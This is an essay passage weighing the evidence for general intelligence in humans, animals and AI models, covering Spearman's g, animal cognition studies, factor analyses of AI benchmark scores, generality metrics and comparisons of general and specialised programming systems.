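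Measurement errors weaken correlations, so Spearman devised a correction and tested it using a shooting target with numbered bands. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of numbers. The man's results correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives 1.01, close to the correct value of 1, since both had aimed at the same numbers. Spearman then applied the correction to the village children and again got a correlation of about 1, this time between what the sensory tests had in common and what the judgements of intelligence had in common. He concluded that the two were the same thing, which was a bold inference from 24 children and a raw correlation of 0.38.

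The general factor (*g*) itself has held up much better. It typically accounts for 38–50% of the variation in scores on human test batteries, according to *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance*. At least half the variation therefore comes from more specific abilities and chance, so two people with the same *g* can have quite different strengths.

### Rival explanations of the factor

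Spearman later came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy, but in 1904 he wrote more carefully of "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The words in brackets mattered because in 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the pattern Spearman had found can arise without any general ability.

Suppose a mind contains a thousand small, independent abilities and every test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests that each use 500 will share about 250, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Tests that use fractions *p* and *q* of the abilities correlate on average at √(*pq*), so three tests that use 81%, 64% and 36% of them would correlate at 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. These are the same correlations as in the example with one shared ability, so nobody could tell from them which kind of mind had produced the scores.

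Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In their model each ability eventually settles at

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the final level of ability *i*, $K_i$ is the level it would have reached alone, and $M_{ij}$ is the help it gets from each point of ability *j*. If reading and vocabulary each gain a quarter of a point from every point of the other, they end up correlating at 0.47, even though the levels they would have reached alone are unrelated and equally spread out.

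Which of these explanations is right affects the variety claim. If *g* comes from a single mechanism, another species or a machine could have the same one. But if *g* comes from overlapping parts or from how people develop, a mind that has different parts and developed differently might have a different general factor, or none.

A more basic limit is that *g* describes differences between individuals and reveals little about what they all share. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) explains the distinction with scurvy. People get scurvy because they eat too little vitamin C and because humans, unlike most mammals, have a genetic defect that stops them from making their own. Everyone has the defect, so it doesn't explain why some people get scurvy and others don't, but nobody would get scurvy without it. Similarly, if everyone had exactly the same general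 learning ability, it would contribute nothing to *g*, but people could still learn chess and chemistry. The breadth claim is about the ability that people share, so *g* is at best indirect evidence for it.

### General factors in other species

Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, looked for something like *g* in 56 genetically varied mice. They gave the mice five learning tasks, which included linking a signal with a shock, choosing the right odour and finding their way around. All the mice could eventually learn every task, so the researchers measured how quickly they learned. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Matzel, Wass and Kolata (2011), in *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, report that a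 later study of 241 mice also found a general factor, with narrower factors such as spatial ability beneath it.

The fast-learning mice might have been fitter, calmer or more curious, so the researchers compared learning with 31 measures of the senses, movement, fitness and fear. Running speed, balance and sensitivity to pain didn't predict learning, and fear predicted it only weakly and inconsistently, but willingness to explore did predict it. The researchers then made mice more willing to explore, some with an anti-anxiety drug and others with twelve days of unfamiliar surroundings, but neither group learned any better. Matzel and colleagues think that learning quickly makes mice explore more, because a fast learner gets used to the safe part of a new place sooner and moves on.

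The experiments are careful, but the resemblance between 38% in mice and about 40% in people is weaker than it looks, because percentages from test batteries of different lengths aren't directly comparable. With five tasks, the first factor accounts for at least 20% of the variation even when the tasks are unrelated, and chance pushes the figure higher in small samples. If all the correlations were equal, 38% across five tasks would mean correlations of only about 0.22, while 40% across ten tests would mean 0.33.

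Other animals give mixed results. Most birds tested so far resemble mice and people, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, but song sparrows needed two factors. In wild African striped mice, the first factor explained only 20.4% of the variation and some tasks didn't fit it at all, so *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no *g*. Even the positive results may not show a general ability. Many animal tasks depend on learning associations, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, warns that a battery of such tasks may measure one ability repeatedly. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* suggests that people may be more inclined to look for a rule, in which case the first factor could explain similar percentages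 of the variation in people and animals but reflect different processes.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed this research in *The evolution of general intelligence* and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but cautioned that researchers had yet to validate interpreting the statistical factor as general intelligence. Critics thought they still read too much into the factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, made the objection that Thomson's example illustrates and questioned ranking species by cognitive ability. The critics are right that the factor alone doesn't establish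 a general ability, though this doesn't show that animals lack one.

Comparisons between species are more useful for assessing the variety claim than comparisons within one. Researchers call a general factor in differences between species *G*, to distinguish it from *g*. Among birds and primates, species that score high on one measure, such as innovation, tool use or learning from others, tend to score high on the rest. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* infers that there are few trade-offs between these abilities, which counts against the variety claim. But *A Modular Mind?* reports that no general factor could explain how long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed on the same physical and social tests. It also cites a study in which one factor wasn't enough to describe the differences among chimpanzees.

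### Children and apes

The best-known comparison of humans with other apes found a much larger gap in social skills than in physical ones. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, and published the results in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). The physical tests covered space, quantity and cause and effect. In one, the child or ape had to pick the cup that hid a reward after the experimenter had moved the cups. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans 59%. The social tests covered communication, understanding others' intentions and copying a demonstrated solution. Children got about 74% of these right and both ape species below 40%, with an especially wide gap in copying.

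If children simply had more of an all-purpose ability, they should have been ahead on both halves. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything else their group knows.

The conclusion fits the data, but the comparison was uneven. The children had the advantage of learning from experimenters of their own species, but they were toddlers, while some of the apes were adults. Human adults are far better than any chimpanzee at reasoning about quantities and causes, and the battery can't show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from further brain development.

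### Intelligence that evolved separately

Apes and humans share most of their evolutionary history, so they are poor evidence of how much general intelligences can differ. Crows and octopuses are better evidence. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's. The last ancestor that octopuses shared with birds and mammals lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

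Crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025). Wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. In 2002 a captive crow of this species named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift out a small bucket of food. She may have invented the hook on the spot, or she may have been applying an inherited habit to a new material, since researchers later saw wild New Caledonian crows bend twigs while making tools. Rooks are stronger evidence of invention, because captive rooks also bent wire into hooks to reach food in 2009, and rooks aren't known to use tools in the wild.

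The octopus is harder to judge. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses that had watched another octopus attack a ball of one colour tended to attack the same colour. The report surprised biologists because octopuses live mostly alone and seem to have little opportunity to learn from one another. They also usually die within a year or two, whereas Burkart and colleagues regard a long, safe life as a precondition for the evolution of large brains. One reply to their review cited the octopus as an apparent exception.

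Flexible problem solving has therefore probably evolved more than once, in brains with very different layouts. This supports the variety claim for mechanisms, but much less for abilities. Someone who knew only chimpanzees would have made a fair guess at what a crow can do to get food just out of reach, without knowing anything about how the crow's brain works.

The similarity in abilities may partly reflect which abilities scientists choose to study. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that researchers overrate skills that resemble human ones and assume that skills which go together in people also go together in other species. In their view, following a pointed finger, using tools and cooperating evolve independently, each in response to a particular environment. Test design also makes it hard to compare how broad different species'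 abilities are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes that experimenters choose tasks of medium difficulty so that individuals will get different scores. Their tests therefore include few tasks that every member of a species can do or that none can.

### Two readings of human success

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Their main evidence for general intelligence is what people have achieved. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. People have flown faster and gone deeper in metal vehicles, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. An instinct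 for building submarines could not have evolved, so the ability to build them must come from a capacity to learn about unfamiliar things.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this capacity with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour or even plan streets for another town. They treat generality as a matter of degree and acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of it. Even so, the argument is better evidence for the breadth claim than *g* is, because it concerns a whole species taking on tasks that evolution couldn't have prepared it for.

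The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby thought that minds only appear to have a single versatile capacity. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) held that whatever makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He described minds as bundles of "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own field, such as spatial relations, contagion or other people's emotions. On this view, as evolution adds more of them, the bundle handles a wider range of things well, without any master algorithm.

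In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) reaches a similar view by comparing animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do unaided, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He places the human mind in a corner of the space of possible minds, well suited to human survival. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

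Kelly's animal examples support the variety claim but do little to weaken the breadth claim. A mind can be worse than a squirrel at remembering acorns and still learn far more kinds of thing. Trade-offs don't rule this out either, since being bad at problems that never arise does no harm. The positive correlations across birds and primates also suggest that the trade-offs are small for the abilities biologists have measured.

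Tooby's bundle has a different difficulty, which is coordination. He accepts that something must choose a specialist for each problem and translate between specialists that store information in different forms. This coordination has to work in every field the mind deals with, including calculus and submarine design, for which evolution supplied no specialist. If it does, the bundle as a whole has the versatility that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and the disagreement is about how a general mind is built.

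### Individuals and their culture

Both readings place the explanation inside one person's head. But no single person could have built a submarine from scratch, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without flying or exploring the seabed. Pothos and Widdows attribute human achievement to communities of knowledge, in which everyone depends on countless discoveries they know little about. They think language made such communities possible and writing made them global. According to Bakshi's summary in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further and treats the "collective brain" as the unit of human intelligence.

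The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861 and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They grew weaker however much they ate, probably because they didn't prepare it in the way that removes a harmful enzyme, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The Yandruwandha need not have been cleverer than the explorers, but they had inherited a way of preparing nardoo that two capable men failed to work out in time.

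Culture can't be the whole explanation, though, because human achievement also needed brains able to use it. Other animals get little from culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took an infant chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She learned to use a spoon and respond to spoken requests, but never said a word. Sauce and Matzel's distinction about scurvy applies here too. Accumulated culture explains most of the difference between people now and people 50,000 years ago, whose brains were much the same, but it can't explain the difference between Gua and the Kelloggs' son, who shared a home.

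The ability to add to a culture may be a difference of degree with new consequences, as when uranium reaches critical mass. If each generation loses more know-how than it discovers, its tools stay simple. Slightly more accurate copying could reverse this, and knowledge would then build up for as long as gains exceeded losses. This would explain how humans can build submarines even though toddlers do no better than chimpanzees at physical puzzles. Pothos and Widdows likewise deny that human intelligence differs qualitatively from that of many animals, apart from complex language.

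Nobody can check this account against a second case, because only one species builds advanced technology. Humans combine broad learning, accurate copying, language, hands and long childhoods, and the record doesn't show which of these any technological species would need. Language models aren't an independent second case, because they learn from human writing, which contains much of humanity's accumulated culture. A model that performs well across many fields may therefore owe its range more to that writing than to any ability to master something new.

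## What tests of AI systems show

Spearman's method works on any table of scores, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to AI models instead of schoolchildren. Each row is a model, and each column is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, some of a model's scores can be used to predict the rest, and the variety claim is somewhat weaker. Other measures describe how evenly a single system performs across tasks.

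### How a table of scores becomes one factor

Analysts usually summarise such a table with principal component analysis. They first rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the scores spread, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. The first component is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The variance it captures is its eigenvalue. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on until the eigenvalues add up to 5.

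If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Five unrelated benchmarks give 1, or 20% of the total variance, while five that correlate at 0.875 give 4.5, or 90%. Small tables can produce a large first component by chance. Analysts therefore shuffle each column thousands of times, which removes any real correlation between benchmarks, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

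### A strong general factor among models

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the cells in his table are empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a possible 5, so the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. In shuffled versions of the table, the first eigenvalue exceeded 2.06 only one time in twenty.

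This share is far higher than the one for human *g*, but that doesn't mean AI models are more general than people. If a teacher gave tests of spelling, arithmetic and long jump to children aged four to fourteen, all the results would correlate, because older children do better at everything. Similarly, newer AI models tend to do better across benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse results over many years will show inflated correlations for this reason. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each core benchmark. When he subtracted a straight-line trend over time from every benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, still far above chance.

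Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in a much larger sample in 2024. According to Krakauer, it accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac called it general achievement instead of general intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. It also rose with model size. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) puts its correlation with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, at about 0.6.

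Zhu's own data are more recent and have no gaps. They come from the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same conditions. Ninety-six model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the comparison with random data supported only one factor. The four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. When Zhu fitted three factors anyway, the leading one accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%.

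Some of the 96 configurations are the same model with different thinking times, so there are fewer than 96 independent cases. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But it used the same leaderboard, so it adds little independent support.

The number of factors also depends on which models and benchmarks researchers choose and how they decide the number of factors to count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest such study, by Burnell and colleagues, covered 29 models and found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. These factors were not independent, since comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51.

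These results count against the variety claim only as it applies to language models, most of which share a basic design and learned from overlapping collections of internet text. Their developers also try to score well on the same benchmarks, and Krakauer points out that this creates a feedback loop with no equivalent in human testing.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to a fall as well as a rise. He grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, so each share in the table is the first eigenvalue divided by 4.

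| Period | Models | First eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 3.16 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 3.66 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 3.21 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a wide range of facts.

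Four models are too few to support that conclusion. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, one table in twenty had a first eigenvalue above 2.56, which is also the first eigenvalue he reports for the last period. With only four models, chance could easily produce a higher value. He acknowledges that the sample is too small for a proper test. His second eigenvalue for the last period, 1.88, is also too high, because the four eigenvalues can't add up to more than 4 and the first two already total 4.44. This is probably because the software multiplied the variance by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 4/3 for four models. Dividing 1.88 by 4/3 gives 1.41.

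A more reliable comparison uses all five core benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from the second period and 77% among seven from the third, both well above chance. Reasoning models can't have caused this fall, because the first ones appeared only as the third period ended. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies that had stopped building models in the same way and begun to specialise, for example by training models heavily on code.

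The correlations could have weakened without any model specialising, because by mid-2024 the leading models were close together and near full marks on several older benchmarks. Similarly, running speed and jumping height correlate strongly across a whole school but much less within its sprint team, whose members are all fast. Zhu's result also makes a collapse unlikely, since a factor accounted for 79% of the variance nearly two years after o1. That figure can't be compared directly with the 90% to show a decline, because the benchmarks differ.

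Krakauer also found that seven of the ten pairs of core benchmarks correlated negatively after he removed the first component. He takes this as evidence of specialisation, inferring that improving one ability weakens another. However, the method produces negative correlations by itself. A student who does better in history than her own average must do worse than that average in another subject, even if studying history does not harm her other work. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the remaining correlations should average about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two loose groups of skills beneath the general factor.

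### How models differ from one another

Zhu tested whether a single general factor predicts benchmark scores as well as three factors do, by hiding each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. With the linear methods that predicted best, using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, three factors increased the error. The scores therefore seem to contain some information beyond the general factor, but not much.

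Differences between models show up more clearly when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes tests of video understanding, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The first component explained only about half the variance in scores. A second, of borderline significance, distinguished models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Most models in the dataset had missing scores, which Epoch estimated from similar cases, so the exact shares of variance are uncertain.

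*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's single capability score and explicitly assumes that one number can represent a model's overall capability. The paper acknowledges that one model can beat another at programming and lose to it at tasks involving images. The assumption still works well as an approximation, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even those of a different kind. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

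Epoch describes two possible reasons for this agreement. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

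The breadth claim needs something like the deep world, where general ability spreads across fields by itself, because in the contingent world people widen a model's range field by field. Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the Claude profile, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also notes that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if general ability spread by itself. Neither observation settles the matter, because training on many specialised tasks might still improve performance on others.

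Models from different companies also differed in how well they generated scientific ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik et al., 2026) tested models on 155 open-ended scientific requests, such as proposing an experiment to detect a new force of nature. A model keeps adding ideas until one is incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score is the number of ideas. Across 19 models, scores correlated at 0.76 with those on a similar test about general topics, so each test accounts for 58% of the variation in the other. Anthropic's models did better on science than their general scores predicted, while OpenAI's levelled off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed-matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, and a version of Claude 3.7 was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

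Mathur and colleagues then combined several models, which together produced more ideas than any single model. Complementary strengths could explain this, though some of the combinations also used more computing. The test rewards quantity more than quality, since an idea could pass with a coherence score of only 15 out of 100, as judged by another language model. Models from different companies probably do differ in how many acceptable ideas they offer, but this difference may not extend to the value of their science.

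### How general a single system is

A general factor describes a population, so it can't reveal whether one particular system is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that can. It requires a scale of difficulty and a record of how often the system succeeds at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the resulting curve. The measure then uses *H*, the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, to calculate a spread:

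$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}$$

Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread. A system that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it has a spread of zero, so it is perfectly general however low that level is. The three systems below have the same capability on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4.

| What the system solves | Ψ | *H* | *S* | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
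| Every task up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Only tasks harder than 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

A program that continues complicated number patterns but fails on simple patterns of another kind would resemble the system in the bottom row. Unlike an average score, the measure separates breadth from strength, but its results depend on whose performance is used to rate difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a cup in a cluttered kitchen is the reverse. If testers rate difficulty by how well people do, machines will seem erratic, and vice versa.

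Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They show that models that score higher on ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle test, don't always give the answers people prefer. Their proposal is sensible, but their version of the formula replaces the spread with the scatter of the solved tasks around their average difficulty. It gives the systems in the top and bottom rows of the table the same generality, because each succeeds over a range two units wide. It also gives a system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 a lower generality than one that solves everything only up to 2.

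Another approach scores a system on several abilities and penalises weak ones. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had defined an AGI score in 2025 as the average over ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, such as knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

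$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities. When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. At lower values of *p*, weak scores pull the result down still more. Fourati's final score is the average of this mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

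Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities, and another scores 60 on each.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven system has the higher arithmetic mean but the lower geometric mean. Neither formula is wrong, because employers' needs differ. An employer who can give the weak part of the job to somebody else would prefer the uneven system, but one who needs the system to do the whole job alone would prefer the even one.

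GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, matched an educated adult in reading, writing and mathematics but scored 0 on storing new long-term memories. The arithmetic mean of its scores was 58%, the geometric mean was 16%, and its score on Fourati's measure was 24%. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 40%. If GPT-5 had scored 30% on memory storage, an improvement that Fourati also considers, its arithmetic mean would have been only three points higher, but its geometric mean would have been about 55%. Much of the low geometric mean therefore reflects one missing ability and an arbitrary substitute for zero.

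The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. Fourati averaged GPT-5's scores on five parts of reasoning and got 70% with an arithmetic mean, 19% with a weighted geometric mean and 5.5% with an unweighted one. The geometric means were much lower because GPT-5 scored zero on one part. He concludes that the original scores were inflated. But a dog would also score close to zero on this measure, since it can't read or do algebra, and dogs have general intelligence as Evans and Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it. Fourati's measure is better suited to judging whether a machine can replace a person at every task than to judging whether it is general.

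### Strange intelligence and the single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale of intelligence because of arbitrary choices of this kind. They conclude that a bizarre failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one test, such as an IQ test, doesn't prove that a system has it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of misleading failure comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This finding challenges critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack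 intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Among current language models, abilities correlate strongly, as the strong first component shows. If one model scores 80, 82 and 79 on three benchmarks and another scores 60, 61 and 58, every choice of positive weights puts the first model ahead. For ranking language models on existing benchmarks, then, the choice of weights matters much less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

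The factor studies do not help compare models with people, because principal component analysis begins by setting every benchmark's average to 0, which removes any weakness that all the models share. If every model scored 40 points below people on visual puzzles, the correlations would be the same as if every model had matched them. If every model scored zero on a task, the scores would have no variance and the analyst would have to leave the task out. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories, for instance. Language models can therefore be very similar to one another and, as a group, very unlike people. The evidence fits this description fairly well, though models from different companies also differ in smaller ways.

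The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* claims that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. This is consistent with the high correlations between benchmarks, because those are correlations between average scores. A model's average on one benchmark predicts its average on another, but not which questions it will get wrong. The essay describes work by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190 whatever their size, yet all the models tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

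Failures like these weaken the claim of breadth more than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might suggest. One strange error proves little, but a steep drop in accuracy after small changes in wording shows that a system had mastered a narrower set of problems than its score implied. The Yale Review also reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier ones. These experiments used models from 2025 or before, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

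ARC-AGI-3, a more recent successor to Chollet's puzzles, places an AI agent in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026 and reported a top score of 0.50% among leading models. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it works. The foundation reported both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and uses 62.7% for comparisons with other models.

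Whether this part of Astra's profile shows a clear gap or none depends on the software used with the model. The higher score reflects both the model and that software, which people designed. It supports the breadth claim if the software's features help with any long task, as a notebook would, but much less if they help mainly with games like these. The scores alone also don't measure how much the model practised on similar games in training, which, on Chollet's definition, matters as much as the result.

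The speed of the change makes it hard to forecast from a list of things AI can't do. Such lists also give a distorted view because, as Epoch AI suspects, benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to attract the most attention. When models master one, attention moves to another that they still fail. AI will therefore keep looking jagged as long as people can find tasks that they can do and it can't, even if those tasks become rarer.

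## What happens when general and specialised systems do the same task

Giving a general system and a purpose-built one the same task tests the breadth claim more directly than benchmarks do, since benchmarks mostly compare general models with one another. If the specialist always wins by a wide margin, people will still have to build a new system for every task that matters, but they may not have to if the general system performs about as well.

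The result means little without a statement of how much data or practice, computing (in training and while answering) and task-specific human engineering each system used. Engineering matters most for the breadth claim, because a system that needs a year of expert work for each new task spreads only as the electric motor did, with people adapting it to each use.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school pupils, with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for solving subtasks. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in 2024 and later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. OpenAI reported both results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

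To make o1-ioi, engineers trained the general model o1 further on hard programming problems and built a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The procedure generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs that the model had written, and grouped the programs whose outputs matched. It then ranked the groups with a scoring formula tuned on earlier olympiads. Using this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field, whereas 50 programs picked at random would have averaged 156.

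For each problem, OpenAI had o3 generate about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Ratings from simulated contests on the website Codeforces show how much each step contributed.

| System | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 | 134 |
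| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 122 |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 |

The contest was unequal because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and gets a reward for the right ones. OpenAI also tested o3 after the event, although on problems newer than its training data. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a general method from that of more training. It does show that hand-built advantages can be short-lived, since the engineers' system beat o1 by 541 points but lost to the next model, o3.

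In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gave a general model from NVIDIA specialised training and ran it during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The system generated hundreds of programs per problem, submitted ten varied ones, and used their scores to improve the next batch, for five rounds. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial. It followed the contestants' time and submission limits but used up to 760 advanced chips.

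The specialist had learned from solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model. With a single attempt per problem at IOI 2025, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points and the specialist 59.4%. Much of the specialist's final score therefore came from repeated attempts and feedback, and GLM-5.2 might have done even better with the same procedure. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already taken OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b to gold level at IOI 2025 by generating, grouping and ranking many programs.

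### The mathematical olympiad

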